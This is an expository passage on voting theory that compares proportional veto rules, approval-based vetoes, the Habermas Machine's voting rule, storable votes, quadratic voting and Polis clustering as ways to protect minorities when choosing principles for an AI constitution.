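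Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro (2024), in *Proportionality for Constrained Public Decisions*, give a simple example in which a proportional result is impossible. Two voters consider two proposals, and exactly one proposal must pass. The first voter wants to pass the first proposal and reject the second, while the second voter wants the reverse. Each voter is half of the electorate, so each should get their way on one of the two decisions. But passing either proposal means rejecting the other, so one voter gets their way on both decisions and the other on neither.

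One response is to deny that the losing voter has a valid complaint. Chingoma and colleagues adapt the standard so that a group can object only if it could reach another permitted result by changing no more decisions than its share entitles it to. The losing voter is entitled to one decision but would have to change two. The adapted standard can therefore be met in the example, but it doesn't help the losing voter.

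Even the weaker standard can be impossible to meet. In another of their examples, four voters answer eight yes-or-no questions, and the only permitted results are the four voters' own ballots. Whichever ballot wins, some voter disagrees with it on every question. That voter is a quarter of the electorate and so is entitled to two decisions, and changing the answers to the first two questions would produce another permitted result. But a different voter disagrees with that result on every question and has the same complaint.

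When the constraints are simple rules such as "if we accept this, we must reject that", Chingoma and colleagues obtain approximate guarantees with a version of equal shares in which prices can differ between decisions. *A Generalised Theory of Proportionality in Collective Decision Making* (Masařík, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2023) covers many kinds of constraints. As Kraiczy and colleagues explain, its positive results for proportional approval voting and Phragmén's rule depend on the constraints forming a matroid, in which a smaller permitted selection can always be enlarged by adding something from a larger one. The constraints don't form a matroid if one principle conflicts with two others that are compatible with each other, which could easily happen in a constitution.

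Ballot writers can also reduce the problem by asking narrower questions. A single vote on whether liberty or the common good comes first has only one winner. Ten votes, on areas such as medical advice, political speech and privacy, could give A seven decisions and B three. The model would then follow different priorities in different areas. This is less coherent than following one general principle, but the model wouldn't get contradictory instructions for the same case.

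### When there is only one place

A proportional rule needs several places or decisions to share out. If voters choose just one statement, n/k equals n, so justified representation applies only when everyone approves the same statement. In the shared example, no statement has everyone's approval, so any choice would meet the standard.

Even unanimous agreement gets little protection. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, every voter approves candidate *a* and one other candidate whom nobody else approves. A rule that elects one of these other candidates instead of *a* still passes, because one voter approves the winner.

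The guarantee applies to a minority of s voters out of n once the list has at least n/s places. B, with 30 of the 100 voters, needs a list of at least four places. A group with 0.5% of the voters, like the Jehovah's Witnesses in Ackerman's comparison, would need 200. With one place, proportional approval voting picks the statement with the most approvals, which in the shared example is an A-statement.

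## Blocking power in proportion to size

When there is only one place to fill, voters can still share the power to rule options out. Moulin (1981) proposed in *The proportional veto principle* that every coalition of voters should have blocking power that grows with its size. Kondratev and Ianovski write in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* (2024) that x% of the voters should be able to block roughly x% of the outcomes, whereas under the majority principle 51% of the voters have all the power.

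### How large a coalition must be

Moulin's principle needs ballots that rank the options. A coalition can be any set of voters, and it blocks an option if all its members prefer the same, sufficiently large set of other options. Ianovski and Kondratev (2021), in *Computing the Proportional Veto Core*, give the exact definition. With n voters and m options, a coalition of t voters can rule out at most

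⌈m × t/n⌉ − 1

options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

With ten options and 100 voters, a coalition of 30 can rule out two options, because 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2. If all 30 prefer the same eight options to the other two, neither of those two can win, even if the members disagree about the order within the eight. A coalition of 10 voters cannot rule out any options.

| Coalition (of 100 voters) | Options it can rule out | Options all members must prefer to those |
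|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | – |
| 11 | 1 | 9 |
| 30 | 2 | 8 |
| 31 | 3 | 7 |
| 51 | 5 | 5 |
| 70 | 6 | 4 |
| 91 | 9 | 1 |

The formula subtracts 1 so that at least one option always remains. Suppose there are ten options and the voters split into ten groups of ten, each with a different least favorite. If ten voters were enough to block an option, the groups would eliminate every option. A coalition therefore needs slightly more than a proportional share of the voters to block an option. Moulin proved that any rule that treats voters alike and gives coalitions more blocking power than this formula will sometimes leave no option at all.

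The proportional veto core is the set of options that no coalition can block. Ianovski and Kondratev show that with many voters, few options and random rankings, the core contains about half of the options on average, so a second rule is needed to choose among them.

The opening example shows how the result can differ from majority rule. Sixty voters rank three options *a*, *b*, *c*, and 40 voters rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A majority prefers *a* to both other options. But the 40 voters are more than a third of the electorate, so they can rule out one of the three options, and they rule out *a*. The 60 rule out *c*, which leaves *b*.

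Whether *b* is the better choice depends on what the options are. If they are candidates for president, *b* would face constant opposition from the 60% who preferred someone else. If they are meeting times, most people could probably attend at *b*, while *a* would leave the hall half empty. If they are settlements of an armed conflict, *a* is unlikely to stop the violence.

### Why some option always survives

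Voting by veto, which Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978, shows why the core is never empty. Each voter suggests one option, and the ballot also includes the status quo, so there is one more option than there are voters. The voters then take turns striking out the remaining option they like least, which leaves one option at the end.

No coalition of three could have blocked this survivor. When there is one more option than voters, three people can rule out three options. To block the survivor, they would therefore need a set of options that all three prefer to it, with at most three options outside the set, including the survivor. But the survivor was still available on each member's turn, so each member struck out an option they liked even less, which must also be outside the set. Those three options and the survivor make four, which is more than the limit allows. The same argument works for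 a coalition of any size.

The result can depend on the order of the turns. Ianovski and Kondratev avoid this with a version called veto by consumption, in which all voters act at once. They wear away their least favorite option at the same speed and move on to their next-worst when it is gone. The last option to disappear wins.

With 100 voters and ten options, each voter wears away a tenth of an option in total, so a coalition of 30 wears away three options' worth. Suppose all 30 prefer the same eight options to the other two. They work only on those two until both are gone, and they have enough weight to finish both before the end, so neither can be the last one left. A coalition of ten wears away exactly one option's worth, so it finishes its worst option only at the very end, which is too late to be sure of blocking it.

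### A graded right instead of a full veto

A bridging rule with a cut-off gives every cluster the same veto. With a cut-off of 0.5, three members of a cluster of five can block a statement that everyone else approves. Under Moulin's principle, five voters out of 100 can block no options if there are 20 or fewer, and only one if there are 21 to 40.

The proportional right to block options also doesn't depend on a clustering algorithm. Any 30 people who agree on their two worst options can rule them out, whatever they think about the rest. Some option always survives, so no group can use its veto to preserve the status quo unless the status quo is on the ballot and wins.

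The two kinds of veto can lead to different results. Suppose the voters in the shared example choose one of the 21 statements, and everyone ranks their own group's statements first, the compromise next and the other group's statements last. The compromise wins under either bridging rule. Under the proportional rule, A can rule out 14 statements and B six. A's 14 include all ten B-statements and the compromise, so an A-statement wins. But if B's members agree on which six A-statements they like least, none of those six can win. They could therefore block the principle that the model should not discuss their religion, which they could not do under either of the proportional rules for filling a list.

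This result depends on how many statements each side has on the ballot. If the ballot had only four A-statements, ten B-statements and the compromise, A could rule out ten options and B four. Each group would then eliminate all of the other's statements, leaving only the compromise.

Someone who controls the ballot can exploit this. Ianovski and Kondratev point out that adding options everyone dislikes weakens the veto core's protection. If three bad options that all 100 voters rank last are added to the original ten, the coalition of 30 can rule out three of the 13. Those three are the bad ones, so the coalition has lost its power over the original ten. Veto by consumption solves this particular problem because all 100 voters help to remove the bad options before anyone starts on the others.

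### What the majority gives up

Letting minorities block the options they like least makes it harder for a majority to get its favorite. With ten options and 100 voters, a group of 70 who rank the options identically can guarantee only that one of their top four wins. The group would need 91 members to guarantee that its favorite wins.

*k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) studies a family of rules that lets a designer choose a point between these two aims. Each voter first gives one point to each of their k favorite options. Each voter then casts k vetoes. For each veto, the voter works up from the bottom of their ranking, eliminating options that have no points left, and takes one point from the first option that still has some. The options that remain at the end win.

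Increasing k protects smaller groups by making it easier for them to block an option. An option that some voters rank last starts with at most one point from each of the other voters, and each voter who ranks it last can take away k points. These opponents are sure to eliminate it if they make up more than 1/(k + 1) of the electorate and k is smaller than the number of options. In the example of the 60 and the 40, *a* wins when k is 1, and *b* wins when k is 2.

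Kizilkaya and Kempe measure the cost by treating voters and options as points in a space, in which people prefer options closer to them. They compare the voters' total distance from the winner with their total distance from the best possible option. For ten options, the worst-case ratios are:

| k | Share of voters that can always stop its worst option | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1/2 | 3 |
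| 2 | More than 1/3 | 5 |
| 3 | More than 1/4 | 7 |
| 9 | More than 1/10 | 19 |

No rule can guarantee a ratio below 3 without using chance. Group B, with 30% of the voters, would need k to be at least 3. These ratios are for the worst possible arrangement of voters and options, so the usual ratio could be much lower.

### The voting rule in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine must choose one statement for a group, so a proportional veto would suit it. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five. Participants privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. A voting rule picks a winner from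 the predicted rankings. Participants then rank several such winners themselves, criticize the top-ranked one, and rank a new set of revised statements.

Both stages use the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other by a majority wins. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes the rule inherently majoritarian, and so a poor fit for a system meant to find common ground. In a group of five, three people with the same favorite always get it, however much the other two dislike it.

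According to Chooi and colleagues, the machine chooses among 16 drafts in each simulated election and puts four of the winners to the participants. Under a proportional veto, two people out of five could rule out six of the 16 drafts, and one person could rule out three. Of the four statements put to the participants, two people could rule out one, and one person could rule out none.

Tessler and colleagues found that minorities influenced the group statements. They converted the texts into numerical vectors and measured where each fell on a line from agreement to disagreement with the question's proposal. They then estimated how much weight each group statement gave to the majority's and the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after participants' critiques.

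Participants' own views still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew 29–32% of the time and the minority 20–26%.

Chooi and colleagues reply that the weights are averages, so they guarantee nothing to a minority in a particular group. The weights also don't show that the Schulze method is fair to minorities. The gain after the critiques probably came from the redrafting, since the voting rule stayed the same. A minority could lose this influence if the model didn't use its critiques, and the vote would not restore it.

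Changing the rule would not require a new system. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* (2025), a later discussion of the Habermas Machine, acknowledges that combining the rankings differently could explicitly amplify minority voices.

### Simulated votes on political statements

Chooi and colleagues compared voting rules by how badly their winners violate the proportional veto. Suppose 30% of the voters all prefer the same 80% of the statements to the winner. A group that size can block the winner if it prefers more than 70% of the statements, so this group exceeds the threshold by 0.10. The blocking measure is the largest such excess for any coalition, or zero if no coalition can block the winner. An A-statement that all of B ranks last among the 21 would have a measure of at least 0.25.

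In the main experiment, a language model, GPT-5 mini, simulated the voters by playing characters from a set of invented adult Americans. Each run had 100 of these personas. The model wrote one statement from each persona's point of view and then ranked all 100 statements as each persona. The voting rules were applied to only 20 voters and 20 statements, but the researchers calculated the blocking measure for all 100 of each. They tested six topics, with 40 such samples per topic.

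The averages for abortion were:

| Rule | Mean blocking measure |
|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 |
| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.0075 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 |
| Plurality (most first places) | 0.0865 |

Schulze's winners were over ten times as open to blocking as those of the veto rule, but the strongest coalition exceeded the requirement by only about one percentage point on average. Schulze did even better on the other five topics. So although the rule can give a minority no influence at all, it rarely came close to doing so here. Plurality did much worse, and on abortion it was worse than picking a statement at random.

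It is unclear how far these results apply to real people, since the same model wrote and ranked the statements. Chooi and colleagues did find the same order of rules in a collection of real preference data, although those votes weren't about political statements written for the experiment.

A language model also wrote common-ground statements itself. When it knew only the topic, its statements on abortion had a mean measure of 0.0103, about the same as Schulze's winners. But when all the voters were conservative personas, the figure rose to 0.28, compared with 0.18 for a random statement and 0.001 for veto by consumption. Giving the model descriptions of the voters lowered its average, but only to 0.11. A model that can guess what most people would accept may be badly wrong about an unusual group, while a vote corrects for this automatically.

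### Who decides which statements count

Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method partly because adding near-copies of a draft doesn't split its support. Chooi and colleagues think this can be a disadvantage. Suppose a language model produces 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable, the Schulze method treats them much like a single option, and a slight majority that prefers the insult can make it win. Under the proportional veto, the insult is 1% of the options, so any group of more than 1% of voters can block it.

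The same feature would hurt the minority if the model produced mostly insults. If 90 of 100 statements were insulting, a minority of 30% could rule out only 29 of them. The usefulness of everyone's veto therefore depends on the source of the statements. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find this source broadly acceptable. One option, used in their experiment, is to generate statements from the viewpoints of randomly chosen voters. This prevents the designer from favoring one side, but a larger group will also have more statements on the ballot.

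### A version for approval ballots

Polis and similar platforms collect approvals rather than rankings. In *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025) show that turning approvals into rankings by breaking ties arbitrarily can lead to a bad outcome. In their example, three voters choose among *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The first approves *b* and *c*, the second *b* and *d*, and the third *c* and *d*. If the tie-breaking puts *a* third on every ballot, the voters' last choices are *d*, *c* and *b* respectively. Their vetoes then eliminate everything except *a*, the only option that nobody approves.

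Their alternative depends on how many options each voter approves. If a group is large enough and each member approves a large enough share of the options, at least one member must approve the winner. The group doesn't need a shared favorite, an agreed set of better options, or even one option that all its members approve.

Under approval voting, an option that no member of a group approves can win even if the group contains up to two thirds of the voters and each member approves at least half of the options. For example, 66 out of 100 voters might spread their approvals evenly over many options, giving each about 33. If the other 34 voters all approved one further option that none of the 66 approves, it would win. With 67 voters in the group, at least one of their options would get at least 34 approvals, and the remaining 33 voters could not outvote it.

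The best possible rule lowers this limit from two thirds to one half. It gives more weight to voters who approve more options. If a voter approves a share f of the options, each approval counts for 1/(1 − f), so each approval counts for two if the voter approves half of the options.

The proof is easier to follow with penalties. Each voter gives a penalty of 1/(1 − f) points to every option they don't approve, and the option with the smallest total wins. This produces the same winner. With m options, each voter gives out m points in total, so 100 voters give out 100 × m points, and the average option gets 100. The winner gets no more than that. Voters who approve at least half of the options give each of the others at least two points, so at most 50 such voters can reject the winner. No rule can do better, because if everyone approved half of the options and the approvals were evenly spread,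 half of the voters would reject any winner.

This gives small groups little protection. A group with 30% of the voters can be sure that at least one member approves the winner only if each member approves more than 70% of the options. In a group with 10% of the voters, each member must approve more than 90%. People who object to most of the options, as minorities often do, get no guarantee. In the shared example, members of B approve 10 or 11 of the 21 statements, and the optimal rule still picks an A-statement.

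Rewarding people for approving more options isn't always fair. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one party that runs 20 candidates and another that runs two. Supporters of the first party can approve more candidates without being any more willing to compromise.

The method protects smaller groups better when it chooses a list. Suppose the voters pick ten statements from a very large number, and every member of a group approves at least 10% of the full set. Under the best rule, the group can end up with no member approving any chosen statement only if it has at most about 35% of the voters (0.9¹⁰). For members who approve half of the full set, the limit falls to about 0.1%. But Halpern and colleagues prove that a rule can't always achieve the best limits of this kind and also satisfy justified representation.

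### Vetoes over a list

Two papers from 2026 extend the ranked version of the veto to several choices. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) starts with a university department that wants to adopt ten guidelines for supervising PhD students. Everyone has to follow all ten, whereas people at a buffet can ignore dishes they dislike. Aziz, Guo and Lederer argue that protecting a group from too many guidelines it strongly opposes may therefore matter more than giving it some that it likes. The same reasoning applies to an AI constitution.

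Their rule lets a coalition keep some of the statements it dislikes off the list. If n voters choose k statements out of m, and all members of a coalition rank the same set of statements below everything else, the coalition can keep one of these off for every n/(m − k + 1) members it has. The coalition must again be slightly larger than the exact multiple.

In the shared example, this comes to 100/12, or about 8.3 voters per statement. If everyone again ranks the compromise below their own group's statements and above the other group's, B's 30 voters can keep three A-statements off the list, and A's 70 voters can keep off eight B-statements. That leaves at most seven A-statements, two B-statements and the compromise, exactly enough to fill the ten places.

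Sequential proportional approval voting produced the same split between A's and B's statements. But with proportional blocking power, if B's members agree on which three A-statements they like least, those three stay off the list. B therefore gets a share of the list and some influence over which of the majority's principles are included.

That share isn't secure, however, because a majority can take the whole list by writing more statements, as it can under approval voting. If A had 20 statements on the ballot instead of ten, it could keep all the B-statements and the compromise off the list. B could still exclude its six least favorite A-statements, but ten others would fill the list.

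Some list always satisfies the requirement. One way to find it is to reverse each ballot and apply the single transferable vote, a well-known proportional rule for ranked ballots, to elect the statements to leave out. In the example, it elects 11 statements to leave out, and the other ten form the list. Another way is to pick a winner from the single-choice veto core, remove it from the ballot and repeat. Finding a suitable list is therefore easy, but Aziz and colleagues prove that checking a proposed list can be computationally very hard.

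### Coalitions that agree only roughly

So far, B's members have all ranked every A-statement below everything else. Real groups are seldom so united, and under the traditional standard for ranked ballots, a coalition can lose its guarantee if a single member ranks one outside candidate too high. Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, found that a coalition need not lose more than one place for each outside candidate that disrupts its agreement, however many members rank that candidate out of line.

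No rule can guarantee a smaller penalty. Suppose three voters, together entitled to both places, choose two of three options and rank them *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*. If *a* and *b* win, the list contains only one of the pair *b* and *c*. The only option outside that pair is *a*, which the first voter ranks above both. Any penalty smaller than one place would require the list to contain both *b* and *c*. The same problem arises whichever two options win.

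Micha and Kizilkaya also show that rights to places and rights to block are symmetric when the outcome is a ranking, so the same penalty applies to vetoes. In the shared example, ten members of B reject the compromise. If they rank it below some of the A-statements, B as a whole can keep only two A-statements off the list instead of three. The other 20 members could act without them, but 20 voters can also block only two. If just one member disagreed, the other 29 could still block three without that person.

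Rankings create a further problem, because an objection to two options together can be stronger than the objection to either one alone. In one of the paper's examples, five voters rank four options. Three rank *b* first and *d* second, and the other two put *b* and *d* in the bottom two places, but in different orders. If the final ranking also starts with *b* and *d*, each option passes a test applied to one option at a time, because the two voters disagree about which is worse. Yet 40% of the voters have their two least favorite options in the top two places. Under Micha and Kizilkaya's stronger test, which applies to the pair together, these two voters can stop *b* and *d* from taking both places.

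## Minorities that care more than the majority

The rules described so far use approvals or rankings, which don't show how much a person has at stake. The political scientist Robert Dahl raised this as a problem for majority rule in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). In a passage that Kendall and Carey quote in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (1968), Dahl imagined a bare majority that slightly prefers one option and a minority almost as large that strongly prefers another. He thought that probably no one would want the majority to win in every such case.

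In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) say that a minority should be able to defeat a majority, but only if the minority really does feel strongly and the majority really is indifferent. Dahl concluded that no realistic rule could achieve this, partly because it is hard to observe how strongly people feel.

### The same votes with different stakes

Suppose a proposal would benefit each of the 70 people in group A by 1 unit and harm each of the 30 people in group B by 5 units. A would gain 70 units in total and B would lose 150, so passing it would cause a net loss of 80. If the proposal instead harmed each member of B by only 0.1 units, B would lose 3 in total and passing it would bring a net gain of 67. If everyone votes for their own interests, the vote is 70 to 30 in both cases.

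| Loss to each member of B | Net effect of passing | Majority rule | Bridging rule with a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −80 | Passes it | Blocks it |
| 0.1 | +67 | Passes it | Blocks it |

The bridging rule blocks the proposal in both cases because nobody in B approves it. If the aim is the largest total gain, each rule happens to give the right result in one case.

Bridging rules respond to whether opponents are concentrated in one group, not to how much they stand to lose. Suppose the 30 people who lose 5 each were 21 members of A and nine of B. The proposal would have 70% approval in both groups, and the minimum rule with a cut-off of 0.5 would pass it despite the net loss of 80.

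Majority rule can also deny an intense minority something new that it wants. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) gives the example of a park that would be worth $100 to each of 10,000 people and would cost each of 11,000 others $2. The majority votes it down, and the community misses out on a net gain of $978,000.

### Points for rankings

The Borda count gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking, and the option with the most points wins. With four options, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second two, the third one and the last none. Baharad and Nitzan (2002), in *Ameliorating Majority Decisiveness through Expression of Preference Intensity*, considered rules of this kind as an alternative to requiring larger majorities.

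With only two options, the Borda count is the same as majority rule. So suppose the ballot has two more proposals, X and Y. Members of A rank the original proposal first, no change second, then X and Y. Members of B rank no change first, then X and Y, and the original proposal last.

| Option | Points from A | Points from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proposal | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| No change | 140 | 90 | 230 |
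| X | 70 | 60 | 130 |
| Y | 0 | 30 | 30 |

No change wins, although 70 of the 100 voters prefer the original proposal. Members of A place the proposal one rank above no change, while members of B place it three ranks below, and 30 × 3 is more than 70 × 1. With these rankings, A would need more than 75 voters to win.

But ranks are a poor measure of stakes. Without Y on the ballot, the original proposal would win by 140 points to 130, though nobody's stakes would have changed. People who lose only 0.1 each might rank the four options just as B does, and the Borda count would then block a proposal with a net gain of 67. In an earlier version of their paper on the subject, Nitzan and Nitzan note that such rules assume strength of preference depends on rank alone, and in the same way for all voters.

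*Balancing democracy* (Nitzan and Nitzan, 2024) compares the Borda count with majority rule by what is sacrificed under each. The sacrifice under majority rule is the overridden lead in Borda points, as a share of the leading option's points. Here that is 20/230, or about 9%. The sacrifice under the Borda count is the majority's margin as a share of the majority, which is 40/70, or 57%. In simulated elections, majority rule involved the smaller sacrifice. But this measure also infers intensity from ranks, so it doesn't distinguish a loss of 5 from a loss of 0.1.

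### Storable votes

Storable votes, which the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, let people save votes for the decisions they care about most. Each voter has one regular vote on every proposal and a stock of bonus votes to use on any of them. This requires at least two decisions, so suppose there is a second proposal with the stakes reversed, which would give each member of A 5 and cost each member of B 1. Everyone has two bonus votes and uses both on the proposal that matters more to them:

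| Proposal | Votes for (A) | Votes against (B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (A gains 1 each, B loses 5 each) | 70 | 90 | Fails |
| Second (A gains 5 each, B loses 1 each) | 210 | 30 | Passes |

Majority rule would pass both, for a net gain of 240. Storable votes raise this to 320 by stopping the first.

A can prevent this if its members coordinate. If each member uses one bonus vote on each proposal, A casts 140 votes on each, while B can cast at most 90 on either. Casella and colleagues show that with two proposals and two bonus votes per person, a coordinated majority can always win both if it is more than one and a half times as large as the minority. More decisions help B. With four proposals and four bonus votes per person, B can put 150 votes on one proposal, and A doesn't have enough votes to match that on all four.

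Casella and colleagues ran laboratory tests in which students voted on two proposals, mostly in committees of five. In those committees, a majority of three disagreed with a minority of two on both proposals. A computer decided how much money each person had at stake. Under majority rule, the minority would never have won.

When all members of a group had the same stakes, the minority won 22–26% of the votes, and its members earned 32–44% as much as members of the majority. When the computer drew each person's stakes separately, the minority won about 15% of the time and its members earned 16–20% as much. People with the same stakes tend to spend their bonus votes on the same proposal, so a minority's results still depend on its cohesion, even under a rule designed to reflect how strongly people care.

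The effect on everyone's total earnings was mixed. Casella and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement over random decisions each rule achieved. Compared with majority rule, storable votes did two percentage points better when groups had common stakes and ten points worse when they didn't. A minority of two in five is just large enough that a coordinated majority can't be certain of winning both votes, so the results provide little evidence about a minority of 30%.

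*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) looked at less uniform groups, using students' reported preferences in Columbia University elections to simulate the effect of one bonus vote. When minority preferences were particularly intense, the minority had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest. When it did win, total welfare rose 85–95% of the time.

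### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting lets people buy votes at a price equal to the square of the number they buy. One vote costs $1, two cost $4 and three cost $9. The money then goes back to all voters in equal shares.

If every vote cost $1, the person with the most at stake could control the outcome. Posner and Weyl imagine one supporter who would gain $1,000 from a project and many opponents who would each lose $50. If each vote raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, it is worth $10 to the supporter but only 50 cents to an opponent. The supporter buys many votes and the opponents buy none, even if their combined losses would exceed $1,000.

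With a quadratic price, the first vote costs $1, the second $3 and the third $5. The price of each extra vote rises roughly in proportion to the number already bought, so a person with twice as much at stake buys about twice as many votes.

Suppose each unit at stake in the original proposal is worth a dollar, votes are priced in cents, and people buy one vote per dollar at stake. The 70 members of A each buy one vote for one cent. The 30 members of B, who each stand to lose five dollars, buy five votes each for 25 cents, and the proposal fails by 150 votes to 70. If each member of B stood to lose only ten cents, they would buy a tenth of a vote each, and the proposal would pass by 70 to 3. Quadratic voting produces the larger total gain in both cases, while majority rule and bridging each failed to do so in at least one.

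This calculation assumes that everyone thinks an extra vote is equally likely to change the result. Posner and Weyl say this is roughly true in large electorates and cite simulations in which a few dozen voters were almost always enough. In smaller groups, someone with unusually strong preferences may judge the odds differently from everyone else and buy too many or too few votes.

### A test on California ballot proposals

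Casella and Sanchez tested simplified versions of both systems in 2016 on four proposals that campaigners were preparing for the California ballot. After unusable responses were excluded, 306 people had used storable votes and 313 had used quadratic voting. Each person in the first group got one bonus vote. Each person in the second could cast either four ordinary votes, three votes worth 1.2 each, two worth 1.5 each or one worth 2. All participants also divided 100 points among the proposals to show how much each one mattered to them.

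Neither system changed any of the four results. The closest vote under quadratic voting was on a proposal to make police check immigration status, which failed by 124.6 to 124.4.

Casella and Sanchez then drew 10,000 new samples from each group's responses to see how similar electorates might have voted. On average across four models of how people vote, the side with fewer voters won at least one contest in 35% of the samples with storable votes and 30% with quadratic voting. When they combined the two groups and used three of these models, that side did so more often with quadratic voting (34%) than with storable votes (18%).

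Average welfare was higher than under majority rule, but the differences were not statistically significant. Some minority wins made the overall outcome worse. Among the samples that used people's actual voting choices and had a minority win, this happened in 28% under storable votes and 36% under quadratic voting. One reason may be that people concentrated their votes too much. In the quadratic group, 40% chose the single heavy vote, though in theory only 24% should have.

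These minorities were simply the smaller side of each question, and the sides were sometimes almost equal. Before any bonus votes, the immigration proposal failed by 129 to 125 in the storable-vote group. A minority needs much less intensity to reverse a result like that than 30 people need to defeat 70.

### Exaggeration and collusion

If a voting rule gives more influence to people who feel strongly, voters have a reason to exaggerate. In ancient Sparta, the assembly voted by shouting, and judges shut in a nearby house decided which side was louder. An intense minority could win, but so could people who shouted loudly without caring much. Rating each option from 0 to 10 has the same weakness, because voters lose nothing by giving a high rating.

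Storable and quadratic votes limit exaggeration because voting on one proposal leaves people with fewer votes or less money for the others. In the laboratory tests, most people cast more votes when they had more at stake, although they made some mistakes.

A budget doesn't prevent people from working together, though. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) describes collusion as the most serious weakness of quadratic voting. Ten votes cost one person 100 units, but ten people can cast one vote each for a total of ten units. Members of B already buy equal numbers of votes, so they would gain only by recruiting people who don't care about the proposal, not by sharing votes among themselves. A group with strong networks can do this more easily than isolated people with equally large stakes.

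### Unequal budgets

When votes cost money, rich people have an advantage because each dollar matters less to them. The quadratic price reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. If a dollar mattered five times as much to members of B as to members of A, members of B might buy one vote each instead of five, and the harmful proposal would pass by 70 to 30.

Georgescu and colleagues therefore favor giving everyone the same number of credits, which have no use outside the vote. With 26 credits each, everyone could buy five votes on the proposal they care about more and one on the other (5² + 1² = 26). In the two-proposal example, the first would fail 150 to 70 and the second would pass 350 to 30.

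But equal credits make it impossible to compare stakes between people. Suppose B's losses were 0.1 and 0.02 instead of 5 and 1. The first proposal would still matter five times as much to B as the second, so B's members would spend their credits in the same way. They would block the first proposal, and the community would lose a net gain of 67. A minority with much more at stake on every proposal would also get no extra credits.

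Casella and Sanchez accept that no way of comparing intensity between people is fully satisfactory. Equal budgets avoid the question by treating everyone's total stakes as equal. This may be the fairest assumption when nobody can check people's claims about their own interests, but it means the rule protects people's priorities rather than their welfare as such.

### Whether caring more should count for more

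Kendall and Carey describe two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four people have mild preferences, while the fourth, Mr. Smith, is exhausted and badly wants to stay in and talk. Kendall and Carey deny that intense preferences should win just because they are intense, although some theorists would say that Mr. Smith should obviously get his way.

A defender of equal budgets can reply that nobody gets more influence overall. Mr. Smith may decide tonight's plans, but he then has fewer votes for the next evening. Posner and Weyl go further and argue that government should advance people's welfare and therefore has to consider how much they gain or lose. Their argument is persuasive about the park, where votes reflect how much people would use it or pay for it, but less so when people care intensely about how others live. Someone who finds another group's religion offensive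 could spend every vote on restricting it, and those votes would count like votes for any other strong preference.

How strongly people feel about a proposal is also different from how much it would harm them. A person may be furious about a change that barely affects them, while someone used to bad treatment may hardly object to more of it. Others may not realize that a proposal would hurt them. No system based on what voters report can reliably detect these differences.

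For this reason, some people think rights should protect against serious harm, regardless of the votes. Saylor Academy's *Majority Rule vs. Minority Rights* traces one version of this idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. A right can protect one person who has no cluster, no allies and no credits left. For example, an AI constitution could prohibit the model from revealing private medical records, and no vote could change this.

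Posner and Weyl object that rights and other limits on majorities protect minorities with strong preferences only crudely, and often cause gridlock. A right either applies or it doesn't, so rights can't be used to weigh moderate losses against moderate gains, as a decision about a park requires. Someone also has to decide which harms are serious enough to warrant protection, and if the majority votes on this, it can leave out harms that only a minority suffers.

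## Minorities that do not form a cluster

Rights cover only harms that somebody has foreseen. Bridging rules don't need this foresight, because an algorithm can find opinion groups from the votes. A minority's protection then depends on the algorithm finding that minority.

### How Polis finds groups

Polis codes an agree vote as 1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Small and colleagues describe how it gets from these votes to opinion groups:

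1. It leaves out people who have voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. It fills each missing vote with the average vote on that statement.
3. It places everyone on a two-dimensional map using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which people's votes vary most.
4. It runs the k-means algorithm on the map. This picks k centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats until the clusters settle. Polis tries every k from two to five.
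5. It keeps the number of clusters with the best silhouette coefficient, which compares how close people are to their own cluster and to the next nearest. A new number must come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it.

Several of these steps can hide a small minority. Suppose 90% of voters agree with a statement and 10% disagree, so the average vote is 0.8. If a member of the 10% hasn't seen the statement, Polis fills in that average as their vote and maps them as someone who nearly agrees with it. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, calls this problematic for democracy because it attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. The filled-in votes affect only the map, since Polis calculates approval rates from real votes.

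The map also omits much of the variation in votes. In the Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing, the horizontal axis, which separated supporters of Uber from opponents, captured 22% of the variation, and the vertical axis captured another 6.2%. The clustering did not use the remaining 72% or so.

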